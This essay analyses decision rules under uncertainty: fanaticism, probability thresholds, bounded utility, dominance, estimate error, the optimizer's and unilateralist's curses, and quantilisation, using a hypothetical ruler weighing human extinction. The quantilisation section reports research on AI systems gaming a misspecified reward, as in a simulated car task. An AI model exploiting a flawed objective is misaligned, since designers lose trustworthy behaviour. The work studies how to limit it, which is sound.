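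Doing nothing scores 0 in both cases only because the agent scores each option relative to doing nothing. The score is still 0 if the future will be worth −8 without the agent's help. The rule therefore doesn't show whether the status quo is bad, and gives no reason to think that inaction is safe.

St Jules suggests several ways to stop giving inaction special status. The agent could compare each option with a random choice among all the options, with the best or worst of them, or with every option in turn. One technical difficulty is that whether one option beats another can depend on what else is available. Another is that an agent that compares options with a random choice must decide whether pressing a button with the left hand and pressing it with the right hand count as one option or two.

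The more serious difficulty is that the rule may lose what made it attractive. In the earlier case, where the future has a 45% chance of being good, the ruler can compare each option with the other. Using the weapon scores −35 against doing nothing, and doing nothing scores 45 − 110 = −65 against using the weapon. The weapon has the better score, so the ruler uses it. With two options, comparing in both directions always gives the maximiser's ranking, because the extra weight on harm applies equally to both options and cancels out.

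With a steeper penalty for large harms, the agent may even take more risks than a maximiser. St Jules compares saving one life for certain with a one in a million chance of saving a million. Suppose each harm counts for its size plus the square of its size. The gamble then scores about −1 against the certain rescue. The certain rescue scores about −1 million against the gamble, because choosing it means losing nearly a million lives in the rare case where the gamble would have succeeded. The agent therefore takes the gamble to avoid the small chance of that much larger loss.

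The agent can keep doing nothing as the baseline and risk letting the asteroid hit, or drop that baseline and risk using the weapon. Someone who refuses to use the weapon because killing everyone would be wrong avoids this choice. A moral constraint against doing harm forbids using the weapon but gives no reason to ignore the asteroid.

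## Ignoring very small probabilities

A project can be almost certain to do good and still have a negative expected value. Suppose it has a one in ten million chance of losing a billion units and otherwise gains one. The possible loss contributes −1,000,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = −100, so the expected value is about −99 and a strict maximiser abandons the project. An agent that ignores every probability below one in a million counts only the gain and values the project at about +1.

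Ignoring small probabilities can also turn a positive expected value negative. A project that almost certainly wastes 1 unit but has a one in ten million chance of gaining a billion has an expected value of about +99, or −1 if the agent ignores that chance. Much longtermist work resembles this project, so an agent that dismisses very unlikely disasters may have to dismiss its own best projects too.

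### The case for fanaticism

Fanaticism is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough gain is always better than a modest gain for certain. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson) defines it precisely as the claim that, for any probability above zero and any finite value *v*, there is a finite value *V* large enough that a gamble with that probability of *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting *v* for certain. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) adds a counterpart for disasters, which says that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse.

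In Wilkinson's main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets, which will certainly save one life, or on research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future, so its expected value is higher even if that chance is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Wilkinson finds preferring the research intuitively wrong, but he gives such intuitions little weight because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment he cites, subjects would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

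The stronger argument is that every alternative has serious drawbacks. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a 99.8% chance of a hundred, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by 10 and its probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the prize is 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and the chance of getting it is below 1 in 10²¹. Although each swap looked like a good deal, the person will now almost certainly die that night instead of living another year.

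Beckstead and Thomas argue that any theory must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory is fanatical because it implies that the whole series of swaps is worth making. A timid theory implies that at least one swap is not worth making, however much larger the new prize is. A non-transitive theory implies that each swap is worth making but the whole series is not, so it violates transitivity, one of the four conditions behind expected utility.

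Beckstead and Thomas give a second series of cases that makes timidity look less sensible. A raffle has a 10% chance of triggering a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to modify the mechanism so that, if triggered, it saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives otherwise. This is clearly an improvement, since at worst it saves one person fewer. Each further modification multiplies the larger number by ten and lowers the smaller one by one, so after a thousand modifications the mechanism, if triggered, saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives 99% of the time and nobody 1% of the time. If every step was an improvement, a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people is better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000. A timid theory implies that some conclusion of this kind is false, and therefore that one of the steps leading to it is not an improvement.

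This is a good argument against timidity, but accepting fanaticism gives an agent little guidance about whether to try. Suppose the project with the one in ten million chance of disaster also has a 1.1 in ten million chance of gaining a billion. Its expected value rises from −99 to +11. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart, so a fanatical agent that is honest about its evidence will often be clueless. Beckstead and Thomas add that reckless theories rank any chance of an infinite payoff, however tiny, above every guaranteed finite one. In Wilkinson's model of the far future, the chances of extreme outcomes make the expected value undefined.

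### Setting a threshold

The idea of treating very small probabilities as zero goes back at least to a letter that Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714. The philosopher Bradley Monton, who defended the idea in 2019, named it Nicolausian discounting after Bernoulli. Monton's argument, as Wilkinson reports it, is that we only live once. Maximising expected value gives good results over a long enough series of choices, but nobody lives long enough for a one in ten million chance to average out.

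Wilkinson grants that this has some force when people choose for themselves. But how well the world goes depends on many people's choices, and across that many choices rare events do happen. Suppose ten million people each carry out an independent copy of the project, and each ignores the danger. Together they gain about 10 million units, but there is a 63% chance that at least one causes a loss of a billion. Like Zhao's argument from repeated choices, this reply depends on the risks being independent, so it is weaker when human survival is at stake.

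Even a single agent can reach conflicting decisions. With a threshold of one in a million, it accepts eleven copies of the project if it considers them one at a time. If it considers them as a package, the chance of at least one disaster is 1.1 in a million, which is above the threshold. The package then has an expected value of about −1,089, so the agent rejects it.

The philosopher Nicholas Smith also defends thresholds. He argues that people with limited time cannot calculate probabilities exactly, so a reasonable rule must tolerate small errors, including treating a tiny probability as zero. Wilkinson answers that a threshold rule must then tolerate small errors too. If an agent may ignore any probability below one in a million, it may also ignore any below two in a million, then three, and eventually every probability.

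The best-known problem is that what a threshold excludes depends on how the agent divides up the outcomes. Suppose the chance of losing a billion is one in 100,000. As a single event, this is well above the threshold, and the project has an expected value of about −9,999. But if the disaster is equally likely to happen on any of a hundred days, the agent can list it as a hundred disasters, each with a chance of one in ten million. All of them fall below the threshold, so the agent ignores them and values the project at +1 again. The agent could ignore any event by describing it in enough detail.

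Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that agents who exclude unlikely states also stop caring how unlikely those states are. Suppose an agent can give up 0.01 units for a safeguard that cuts the chance of the billion-unit loss from one in ten million to one in a hundred million. The safeguard reduces the expected loss by 90 units, but an agent that treats the risk as zero will not make this trade. This is alarming for anyone who handles dangerous technology.

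Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which they call tail discounting. The agent sorts the outcomes by value and gives almost no weight to the worst ones, as long as their total probability stays below one in a million. It does the same with the best ones, and uses the neglected outcomes only to break ties. Suppose the losses in the hundred-day example differ slightly in size. The agent then neglects only the nine worst days, because a tenth would bring their total probability up to the threshold. The other 91 still count, so the project is worth about −9,100 and the agent abandons it. The agent will also choose the safeguard if the options are otherwise equal, but not if the safeguard costs anything.

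Tail discounting still ignores a one in ten million chance of losing a billion, so the original project keeps its value of +1. In its simplest form, it also makes the project's value drop suddenly from +1 to about −999 as the chance of the loss rises past one in a million. Counting only the part of an outcome's probability beyond the threshold smooths this drop, but Cibinel (2023) argues in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* that every precise version either gives verdicts much like the fanatical ones it was meant to avoid or produces circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with the context doesn't help.

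The effect of a threshold depends on which probabilities it applies to. Suppose a donation lowers the risk of human extinction from 1% to 0.99999%. If the agent applies the threshold to possible states of the world, the donation counts in full, because the probabilities of extinction and survival are both far above the threshold. But if the agent applies it to the differences the donation might make, the agent ignores the one in ten million chance of preventing extinction. A threshold therefore undermines the case for this kind of longtermist work only if the agent evaluates its own contribution rather than the state of the world, and doing so conflicts with benevolence.

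### Putting a bound on value

An agent can avoid fanaticism without ignoring any probability by limiting how much an outcome can count. Suppose utility rises with the total value of the world, *w*, but can never reach a million or fall to minus a million:

Utility = *w* ÷ (1 + |*w*| ÷ 1,000,000)

If the rest of the world is worth 0, a gain of 1 counts as almost exactly 1, while a loss of a billion counts as about −999,000. At a probability of one in ten million, that loss lowers the project's score by only 0.1, so the project scores +0.9 and the agent goes ahead. The long shot that wastes 1 unit for a chance of gaining a billion scores −0.9, so the agent gives it up.

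The main advantage of this approach is that the agent still maximises expected utility, so it satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and no money pump works against it. The drawbacks concern the value it assigns to outcomes.

One of them is that the agent's choices depend strangely on the size of the stakes. Wilkinson argues that multiplying every value in a choice by the same number should not change which option is better. But suppose a smaller version of the project offers a gain of 0.001 and the same chance of losing a million. The loss counts as −500,000 and contributes −0.05, so the agent refuses. Yet it accepts the full version, where the gain and loss are both a thousand times larger, because a loss of a billion counts as only twice as bad as a loss of a million.

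A bound also makes choices depend on value that already exists elsewhere. Suppose the agent learns that a distant galaxy, which nobody on Earth can ever affect, contains happy lives worth 9 million units. Utility is now close to its upper limit, so a further gain of 1 adds only 0.01. The loss of a billion would still push utility almost to its lower limit, and contributes about −0.19 to the project's score. The score falls from +0.9 to −0.18, so the agent should now stop, even though the project itself hasn't changed.

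Beckstead and Thomas show that every timid theory has some implication of this kind, whether or not it sets a bound. They compare two prospects. One gives *n* lives with a probability slightly above *p*, and the other gives a trillion times more lives with probability *p*. Timid theories imply that in some such case the second prospect is no better, because the larger prize doesn't make up for the slightly lower probability. Suppose that *n* lives will exist in another galaxy with probability *p* whatever the agent does. The agent's choice is then between a minuscule extra chance of creating *n* lives and a far greater chance of creating a trillion times as many. The second option seems obviously better, but the timid theory implies that it is not, because the totals are the same as before.

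The effect of a bound on the sign of the future's expected value depends on whether it limits both good and bad. Beckstead and Thomas are especially doubtful of a lower limit, since additional years of misery don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate. But an agent that limits only the good becomes pessimistic about the future. Suppose the future has a 99.9% chance of being worth +1 million and a 0.1% chance of being worth −1 million, for an expected value of +998,000. If no amount of good can count for more than 100, the expected value becomes 99.9 − 1,000, or about −900, and the agent should prefer extinction.

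### Requiring only the avoidance of dominated options

Tarsney's rule forbids only stochastically dominated options, but uncertainty about the rest of the world can make it much stricter than it sounds.

For example, suppose a gamble is equally likely to save two lives or cause one death, and the alternative is to do nothing. Without other uncertainty, neither option dominates. Now suppose the rest of the world has an unknown value that does not depend on the gamble, and let *x* be any level of total value.

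1. Winning lifts the total to *x* if the rest of the world is worth less than *x* but no more than 2 units less.
2. Losing drags the total below *x* if the rest of the world is worth at least *x* but less than 1 unit more.
3. Winning and losing are equally likely, so the gamble improves the chance of reaching *x* if the rest of the world is more likely to fall in the two-unit range below *x* than in the one-unit range above it.
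4. The range below is twice as wide. If the agent's uncertainty is spread so evenly that the probability density never changes by more than a factor of two within three units, the range below is always the more likely one.
5. The gamble then gives a better chance of reaching every level of value, so it dominates doing nothing.

This argument works in general only if the agent's uncertainty covers a wide range and the probability of extreme values falls off no faster than exponentially. Tarsney thinks both conditions hold for anyone who cares about the total value of the world. Nobody knows how many galaxies lie beyond the observable universe, or whether any lives there are good or bad. An agent with even some confidence in a thick-tailed distribution also ends up with thick tails overall. He admits that an infinite universe would complicate the argument.

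The effect is strong even with modest uncertainty. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that the value of the rest of the world lies within a range equivalent to 1,000 lives. It can take a gamble with a 50% chance of causing one death and a smaller chance of saving two people. The gamble has positive expected value if the chance of saving them is above 25%, and it dominates doing nothing if that chance is above about 25.2%. But if the gamble could save 2,000 people, its expected value is positive above 0.025%, while dominance requires about 0.3%, twelve times as much. Between those two figures, the agent may take or decline the gamble.

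Long shots are optional when their probabilities are small enough. Tarsney's rough limit is 1 divided by the width of the range that contains the middle 50% of the agent's uncertainty about the rest of the world. He suggests that this range is at least a billion lives wide, which gives a limit of one in a billion or less.

The one in ten million chance of disaster is above that limit. If the agent's uncertainty has the exponential shape that Tarsney uses in his examples, doing nothing dominates the project once the middle range is wider than about 14 million lives. The agent must still abandon the project. If the disaster instead had a probability of 10⁻³⁰ and a size of 10³², the expected value would again be −99, but neither option would dominate with a range of a billion, so the agent could go ahead. Tarsney's rule can permit trying when its expected value is negative, but it never requires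 it, because an option with a lower finite expected value cannot dominate.

It is odd that unseen galaxies should affect what someone ought to do here. Tarsney replies with a story about Methuselah, the only being in his universe, who can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500. He may reasonably choose either. Then he learns that a magic box will later add or subtract an unknown number of years, probably thousands. The safe choice no longer guarantees him anything, and the gamble now gives him a better chance of reaching any total he might hope for. It is hard to see what reason he could still have to refuse the gamble.

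Wilkinson finds a weakness in this defence. Suppose a long shot is dominant because an agent is uncertain how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley, a civilisation historians know little about. After years of research, the agent could learn the exact answer. Whatever it was, an agent who rejects fanaticism would then no longer consider the long shot better. So the agent must prefer the long shot today while knowing that full information would remove the preference. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism. It is less damaging to Tarsney's rule, which would only make the safe option permissible after the research, than to a rule that would then forbid the long shot. Even so, Methuselah's reason for gambling looks weaker if he knows that opening the box early would always remove it.

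The table compares the rules in three cases. The project has a one in ten million chance of losing a billion, and the long shot has the same chance of gaining a billion. Survival has a 45% chance of being worth +100 and a 55% chance of being worth −100. The last row assumes that the middle range of the agent's uncertainty is a billion units wide.

| Rule | Project | Long shot | Survival or extinction |
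|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected value | −99, stop | +99, try | −10, extinction |
| Ignore chances below one in a million | +1, try | −1, stop | −10, extinction |
| Bound utility at a million either way | +0.9, try | −0.9, stop | −10, extinction |
| Avoid only dominated options | Must stop | Must try | Extinction |

None of these rules helps R. N. Smart's ruler in the last case, because the ruler's pessimism rests on ordinary probabilities and moderate stakes. Under Tarsney's rule, using the weapon dominates doing nothing once the middle range is wider than about 690 units. This is worse for the ruler than a maximiser's verdict because it does not depend on risk neutrality. However, Tarsney lets moral reasons other than total value count towards an option's worth. A ruler who gives the moral reason against killing everyone a weight of more than 10 units can therefore refuse, but that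 reason, not the dominance rule, justifies the refusal.

The ruler has more freedom if the future's possible value is vast compared with the uncertainty about everything else. If the future might be worth 10⁵² or −10⁵², and the middle range is only a billion wide, neither option dominates, so Tarsney's rule permits the ruler either to leave humanity alone or to use the weapon.

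## Allowing for error in one's own estimate

The ruler's estimate of −10 for survival rests on guesses about happiness, suffering and the distant future. An agent that knows how rough its guesses are can correct the estimate and still choose the best option, which is consistent with strict maximisation. The agent can also keep the estimate and stop looking for the best option, but this departs from maximisation and needs a separate justification.

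### Combining an estimate with a prior

Suppose an agent calculates that an attempt to improve the future is worth −5 compared with doing nothing. Before calculating, it already had some idea of how well such attempts usually turn out, which statisticians call a prior. If the prior and the error in the calculation both follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), Bayes's rule gives

Adjusted value = (*m* ÷ *s* + *e* ÷ *v*) ÷ (1 ÷ *s* + 1 ÷ *v*)

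Here *m* and *s* are the mean and variance of the prior, *e* is the estimate, and *v* is the variance of the estimate's error. Variance is the square of the standard deviation. A figure with a larger variance is less reliable, so it gets less weight.

If the prior has a mean of +1 and a variance of 1, and the estimate of −5 has an error variance of 9, the adjusted value is (1 − 5/9) ÷ (1 + 1/9) = +0.4, because the prior gets nine tenths of the weight. A maximiser should therefore make the attempt, even though the estimate was negative. The attempt's true value still has about a one in three chance of being below zero.

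The table shows the adjusted value of the same estimate for other priors and errors. The prior's variance is always 1.

| Variance of the error | Prior mean +1 | Prior mean 0 | Prior mean −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2.5 | −3 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −1 | −1.8 |
| 9 | +0.4 | −0.5 | −1.4 |
| 99 | +0.94 | −0.05 | −1.04 |

Allowing for error changes the sign of a negative estimate only if the agent had grounds for optimism before it calculated. With a prior mean of zero, the adjustment only brings the estimate closer to zero. A maximising ruler would still use the weapon if survival were worth −0.05, though a much smaller reason against killing everyone would then outweigh the calculation.

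The agent should also make this adjustment only once. An estimate from a spreadsheet or a single line of argument needs it. But if the agent drew on everything it knew when it put the chance of a good future at 45%, the resulting expected value of −10 already reflects its prior, and adjusting again would count the prior twice.

### Karnofsky's case against literal estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for such adjustments in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He objects to ranking charities by a formula whose inputs are mostly guesses, even if the guesses are as likely to be too low as too high. In one of his examples, a new restaurant has three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one has 200 averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the older one. A beer-rating site he describes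 adds ten imaginary reviews to every beer, at the site's average of 3.66. With the same adjustment, the new restaurant would score 3.97 and the older one 4.70.

The same reasoning can reduce the weight given to enormous claims, such as a stranger's threat to do vast harm unless you hand over $10. Karnofsky gives the value of an action a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and supposes that a claim of size *X* has an error with a standard deviation of *X*. The adjusted value is then *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1), which is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10, and about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000. Someone who instead assumes that the claim is 99.99% likely to be wrong still values it at 0.0001*X*, which grows without limit as *X* increases.

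The philosopher Toby Ord replied in the comments that he agreed with adjusting estimates but thought a normal or log-normal prior was wrong for cases like the stranger's threat. Karnofsky answered that such priors are more reasonable there than Ord thinks, and that most of his own argument doesn't depend on them. But the formula for enormous claims does depend on the prior's shape. If the prior is a standard Cauchy distribution, the thick-tailed curve from Wilkinson's argument, the adjusted value levels off at about 0.95 as the claim grows, instead of shrinking towards zero. With even thicker tails, it keeps rising. Nobody has the data to determine how thick the tails should be for the value of the far future.

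The centre of the prior is just as disputable. Karnofsky asks whether the prior for a deworming charity should come from other deworming charities, health charities in general, or all altruistic spending, and says that "reference classes are debatable". David Barry, a commenter, showed how much the spread matters too. In his example, a charity among the best 5% saves a life for $100. The typical cost per life is then about $4,500 if the middle 95% of charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but about $260 if they differ by a factor of ten.

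An agent can collect more examples of charities, but it has no completed futures from which to take an average. It could start from the rise in human living standards, which suggests a positive mean, or from the growth of factory farming, which suggests a negative one. It could also look at past decisions to kill many people for a greater good, whose terrible record counts against using the weapon. But a pessimist will reply that those killings left survivors to suffer, while the weapon leaves nobody. Since the weapon is good exactly to the extent that survival is bad, the agent needs one prior for both, and the formula cannot supply it.

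Karnofsky prefers to form his prior by intuition because he thinks a formal one would leave out too much of what he knows. He admits that trusting one's gut can become an excuse for believing what one wants, which is a serious danger for an agent that dislikes a negative verdict. With an estimate of −5 and an error variance of 9, any prior mean above about 0.56 makes the result positive, so the agent could easily pick a prior that gives the answer it hoped for.

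All of this is compatible with maximising. Ord pointed out that Karnofsky's post criticises a way of calculating expected value, and that an agent can still choose the option whose correctly calculated value is highest. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the post, accepted expected value as a goal but saw a deeper practical problem with calculating it explicitly, which he compared to explaining the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth. If he is right, the agent may do better relying on rough judgements about which institutions and incentives are good than on any estimate of the future's value, even a corrected one.

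### The option that scores best

A further error arises when an agent compares several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option tends to turn out worse than estimated, even if no single estimate is biased. Some estimates are too high by chance, and the options they belong to are more likely to be chosen.

In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, reproduced in the entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth 0, and the agent estimates each one independently with a standard error of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an agent that picks that option can expect to be disappointed by that amount. The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values are further apart, because estimation error then has less influence on which option gets the highest estimate. In a correction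 to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) replaced some faulty simulation results but kept this finding.

The curse is worse when some estimates are much rougher than others. Suppose one project is known to be worth +1, and ten speculative projects are all worth 0 but have estimates with a standard error of 3. At least one speculative project will seem better than the known one about 99% of the time, and the highest speculative estimate will average about 4.6. An agent that searches widely for ways to prevent a bad future should therefore be most suspicious when the plan with the highest estimate is drastic and untried.

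The optimiser's curse does not help someone who wants to keep trying when the expected value is negative. If the agent compares three equally good attempts and the highest estimate is −1, their true value is probably lower, at around −1.85. The curse can also mean that an attempt with a positive estimate is worse than doing nothing. It helps the ruler only if using the weapon is the option that had the highest estimate.

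Smith and Winkler propose adjusting every estimate towards a prior before choosing, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". If the prior is right, the chosen option is no longer worse, on average, than its estimate. The adjustment does not change the ranking of options with the same prior and equally reliable estimates, but it can move a well-understood option above a speculative one. *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, notes that its author's paper on the problem, published a year after Smith and Winkler's, also used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which the agent learns part of its prior from the whole group of options. This works well for a company comparing fifty investments, but an agent estimating the value of humanity's only future has no such group to learn from.

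Avoiding formulas does not prevent the optimizer's curse. Coverage Critic's *The optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) points out that a donor who compares charities informally is still uncertain, possibly biased, and looking for the best charity.

### When any one of many agents can act

Errors in estimating an action's value are more dangerous when any one of many agents can take the action alone. In 1859 Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits into Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have done so and had not. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this example in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* to illustrate what they call the unilateralist's curse, in which the person who acts tends to be the one who most overestimates the benefits, even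 if everyone wants what is best for all.

Let *V* be the true value of the act, *N* the number of agents, and F(*x*) the probability that an agent's error is below *x*. If *V* is negative, the probability that at least one agent thinks the act is good is

P = 1 − F(−*V*)ᴺ

Suppose an irreversible act is worth −1 and ten agents judge it independently, each with a standard error of 1. Each agent has about an 84% chance of correctly judging it to be bad. The chance that all ten judge it to be bad is 0.84¹⁰, or about 18%, so the chance that at least one thinks it is good is about 82%, compared with 16% for a single agent.

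The same formula applies to agents who can each spoil something good. If ten rulers had R. N. Smart's weapon and survival were really worth +1, the chance that at least one of them would judge survival to be bad would again be 82%. A ruler who judges it bad while the other nine disagree should suspect an unusually pessimistic error in their own estimate.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The agents can share their data and reasoning before anyone acts, although they may not know who the others are and may still disagree afterwards. An agent that cannot consult the others can ask what the act would be worth if its own estimate were the highest, because its decision makes a difference only in that case. If acts have an average value of 0, and both their values and the agents' errors have a variance of 1, each of two agents should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and each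 of four only if its estimate is above 1. If the ten agents in the example acted only on estimates above 1, the chance of a mistake would fall from 82% to 21%.

Agents can also keep their own opinions but leave the decision to existing laws, to a majority vote, or to their best guess about how a vote would go. If at least six of the ten agents had to be in favour, the chance of a mistake would be about 0.2%. This figure assumes that the agents' errors are independent. If all ten rely on the same flawed argument, a vote is no more reliable than one agent's judgement.

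A maximiser can accept some of these remedies more easily than others. Adjusting its estimate to account for the fact that everyone else would refuse to act only improves the estimate. But if its fully corrected estimate still favours acting and it obeys a vote against acting, it has stopped maximising in that case. It could argue that everyone gets better results if they all obey such votes, but that is an argument for following a rule rather than maximising in each case.

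The main objection is that deference would have prevented many good acts. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with the same access presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds Oskar Schindler, Harriet Tubman, and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 dismissed a false warning of an American missile attack. It argues that people already conform too much and that a principle of conformity would further obstruct progress.

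Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful rebels may be easier to remember than harmful ones. They add that the unilateralist's curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting excessive respect for authority, but that this does not make it harmless now. A commenter on the critical post has a better reply, that the model assumes everyone is aiming at the common good. The officials Schindler defied wanted the people he saved to die, so he owed them no deference.

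Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, argues that institutions often deal with the curse already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later testing exists to catch the dangers. The curse matters most where no such protection exists, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. The historical objection to deference is therefore strong in science and politics, where others can correct a mistake, but weak in the ruler's case, because nobody would be left to correct one.

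The unilateralist's curse also gives agents less reason to try when an attempt could backfire irreversibly. If several well-informed groups have considered the same project and declined it, the next group should wonder why its estimate is positive. If all the groups independently conclude that survival is bad, the curse gives no reason to doubt that conclusion.

### Settling for good enough

An agent that distrusts its own calculations might stop aiming for the best result. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that meets some standard instead of searching for the best one. For people with limited time and information, this can be a sensible way to pursue the best results overall. The philosopher Michael Slote departed from maximisation itself by arguing that agents may satisfice even when they know that a better option exists.

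It is hard to say what counts as good enough when the future looks bad. If survival is worth −10 and using the weapon would bring the total to 0, a standard of 0 requires the ruler to use the weapon, just as maximisation does. A standard of −10 allows the ruler either to use the weapon or to leave humanity alone, but the ruler would need a reason for choosing that standard other than that it allows survival.

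Defining "good enough" relative to the best option also has problems. Suppose the agent has no weapon, doing nothing is worth −8 and trying is worth −8.1. If an option must have at least 90% of the best available value, the threshold is 0.9 × (−8) = −7.2, which even the best option doesn't meet. A fixed margin works better. An agent that accepts anything within 1 unit of the best may try, because trying is only 0.1 units worse than doing nothing. But under the same margin, the ruler may not spare humanity, because survival is 10 units worse than using the weapon.

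The philosopher Ben Bradley objects that satisficing permits needless harm. If the standard is −20 and doing nothing leaves the world at −8, the agent may deliberately bring the world down to −20 for no reason. One could forbid any option worse than doing nothing, but this would also forbid trying when its expected value is −8.1. Or one could let the agent fall short of the best option only when that option requires the agent to make a sacrifice. This rules out pointless harm, but doing nothing seldom requires much sacrifice, so this version would rarely permit trying.

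### Choosing at random from ordinary actions

Quantilisation is a more precise way to limit optimisation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) describes Jessica Taylor's proposal to use it in AI systems whose goals leave out something their designers care about. A quantiliser starts with a range of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how common they are. It ranks them by expected utility and chooses at random from the best fraction *q*.

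Suppose there are 100 equally common actions, and one of them does 1,000 units of harm that the agent's estimate leaves out. Ordinary behaviour has an expected hidden harm of 10 units. If the harmful action also has the highest score, a maximiser will choose it and cause all 1,000 units. A quantiliser with *q* at 0.1 will choose it one time in ten, so its expected hidden harm is 100 units.

A quantiliser chooses at random from only the best fraction *q* of ordinary actions, so it is at most 1/*q* times as likely as usual to take any given action. The expected hidden harm is therefore also at most 1/*q* times its ordinary level, whichever actions cause it. If one ruler in a billion would ordinarily use the weapon, a quantiliser with *q* at 0.1 would use it with a probability of at most one in 100 million, however high that action scored.

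A quantiliser may also try when trying has a negative expected value. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 and makes up 5% of ordinary behaviour, the best attempt is worth −1 and makes up another 5%, and everything else is worse. With *q* at 0.1, the agent does nothing half the time and makes the attempt the other half, so its expected value is −0.5. An agent that trusted its estimates would have no reason to accept that loss.

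The method therefore depends on distrusting the estimates, but it does not correct them. A maximiser that suspected hidden costs would assign them probabilities, subtract the expected cost from each option and choose the best. A quantiliser instead guards against the worst pattern of errors, much as the worst-expectation rule guards against the worst probabilities. Giving the worst case so much weight needs a justification, and the most plausible one is that the agent has no idea where its errors lie but does know that ordinary behaviour is fairly safe.

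According to *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019), the guarantee holds only if the average hidden harm of ordinary actions is limited and any hidden benefits are too. Quantilisation then gives the best guarantee available. If both hidden harms and hidden benefits could be unlimited, only copying ordinary behaviour has any guarantee. An estimate of the far future could easily leave out enormous goods as well as enormous harms, so the mathematical case for a quantiliser is weaker there than in Taylor's original setting.

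Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks in which the stated reward was a poor guide to success. In one, a program earned reward for moving a car to the right when its real task was to reach a finishing line as quickly as possible. Quantilisers did better than programs that maximised the stated reward in all three tasks. One quantiliser did much better than programs that imitated people in one task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than the imitators in the other two. This is reasonable evidence against maximising a faulty objective, but only weak evidence that quantilising is better than behaving normally.

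A satisficing agent might meet its standard by handing the decision to a maximiser. MIRI mentions as an advantage of quantilisers that they will rarely do this if it is rare in ordinary behaviour. But Taylor found that quantilisers can do badly when they choose repeatedly. If an agent makes three choices in a row with *q* at 0.1, a harmful sequence can become 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as it ordinarily is. The guarantee is also only as good as the behaviour it starts from, so a limit of ten times the harm of ordinary behaviour will offer little reassurance to someone who thinks that behaviour is already leading to a miserable future.

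## Following fixed rules instead of calculating

A quantiliser ranks its options using estimates that it treats as unreliable. An agent might instead ignore its estimates when choosing and follow a fixed rule, such as never killing anyone, while still believing that the best act is the one with the best results. Many consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, think this is sensible, though it can look confused to accept a standard and then decline to apply it.

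### The aim and the method

A criterion of rightness specifies what makes an act right, while a decision procedure is the method an agent should use to choose. The two can differ. For example, success for people with insomnia means falling asleep, but repeatedly checking whether they have succeeded keeps them awake.

In *Act-utilitarianism*, R. Eugene Bales (1971) defended the theory that an act is right if no alternative would produce more welfare. Critics had rejected this theory because people who tried to apply it ran into practical difficulties and paradoxes. Bales replied that these are faults in a decision procedure, and that the theory may still be correct about what makes acts right. In *Act utilitarianism*, Eggleston (2014) uses the term "indirect utilitarianism" for views that separate the decision procedure from what makes acts right, and associates them with R. M. Hare and Peter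 Railton. In *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, Hooker argues that consequentialists should recommend a decision procedure in which rules dominate.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) explains why such a procedure might serve an aim better than pursuing the aim directly. He calls a theory indirectly self-defeating when people who try to achieve the aims it gives them achieve those aims less well. He excludes failures due to incompetence, such as that of a thief who steals for profit but keeps getting caught. His example is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is to make her books as good as possible. This desire sometimes drives her to work until she collapses, exhausted and depressed. But if she cared less about her books, her work would bore her, and she would be less happy overall.

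Parfit thinks consequentialism is probably self-defeating in this way if everyone tries to follow it directly. People get most of their happiness from loving particular people and doing work they care about, and they would lose much of it if they always aimed at the good of the whole world. People also deceive themselves, so someone who wants a person dead can easily come to believe the death would be for the best. Results would therefore be better if everyone were strongly disposed not to kill, even when they believed killing would improve the outcome. This does not refute consequentialism, because a consequentialist who knows these facts should try to acquire the better dispositions.

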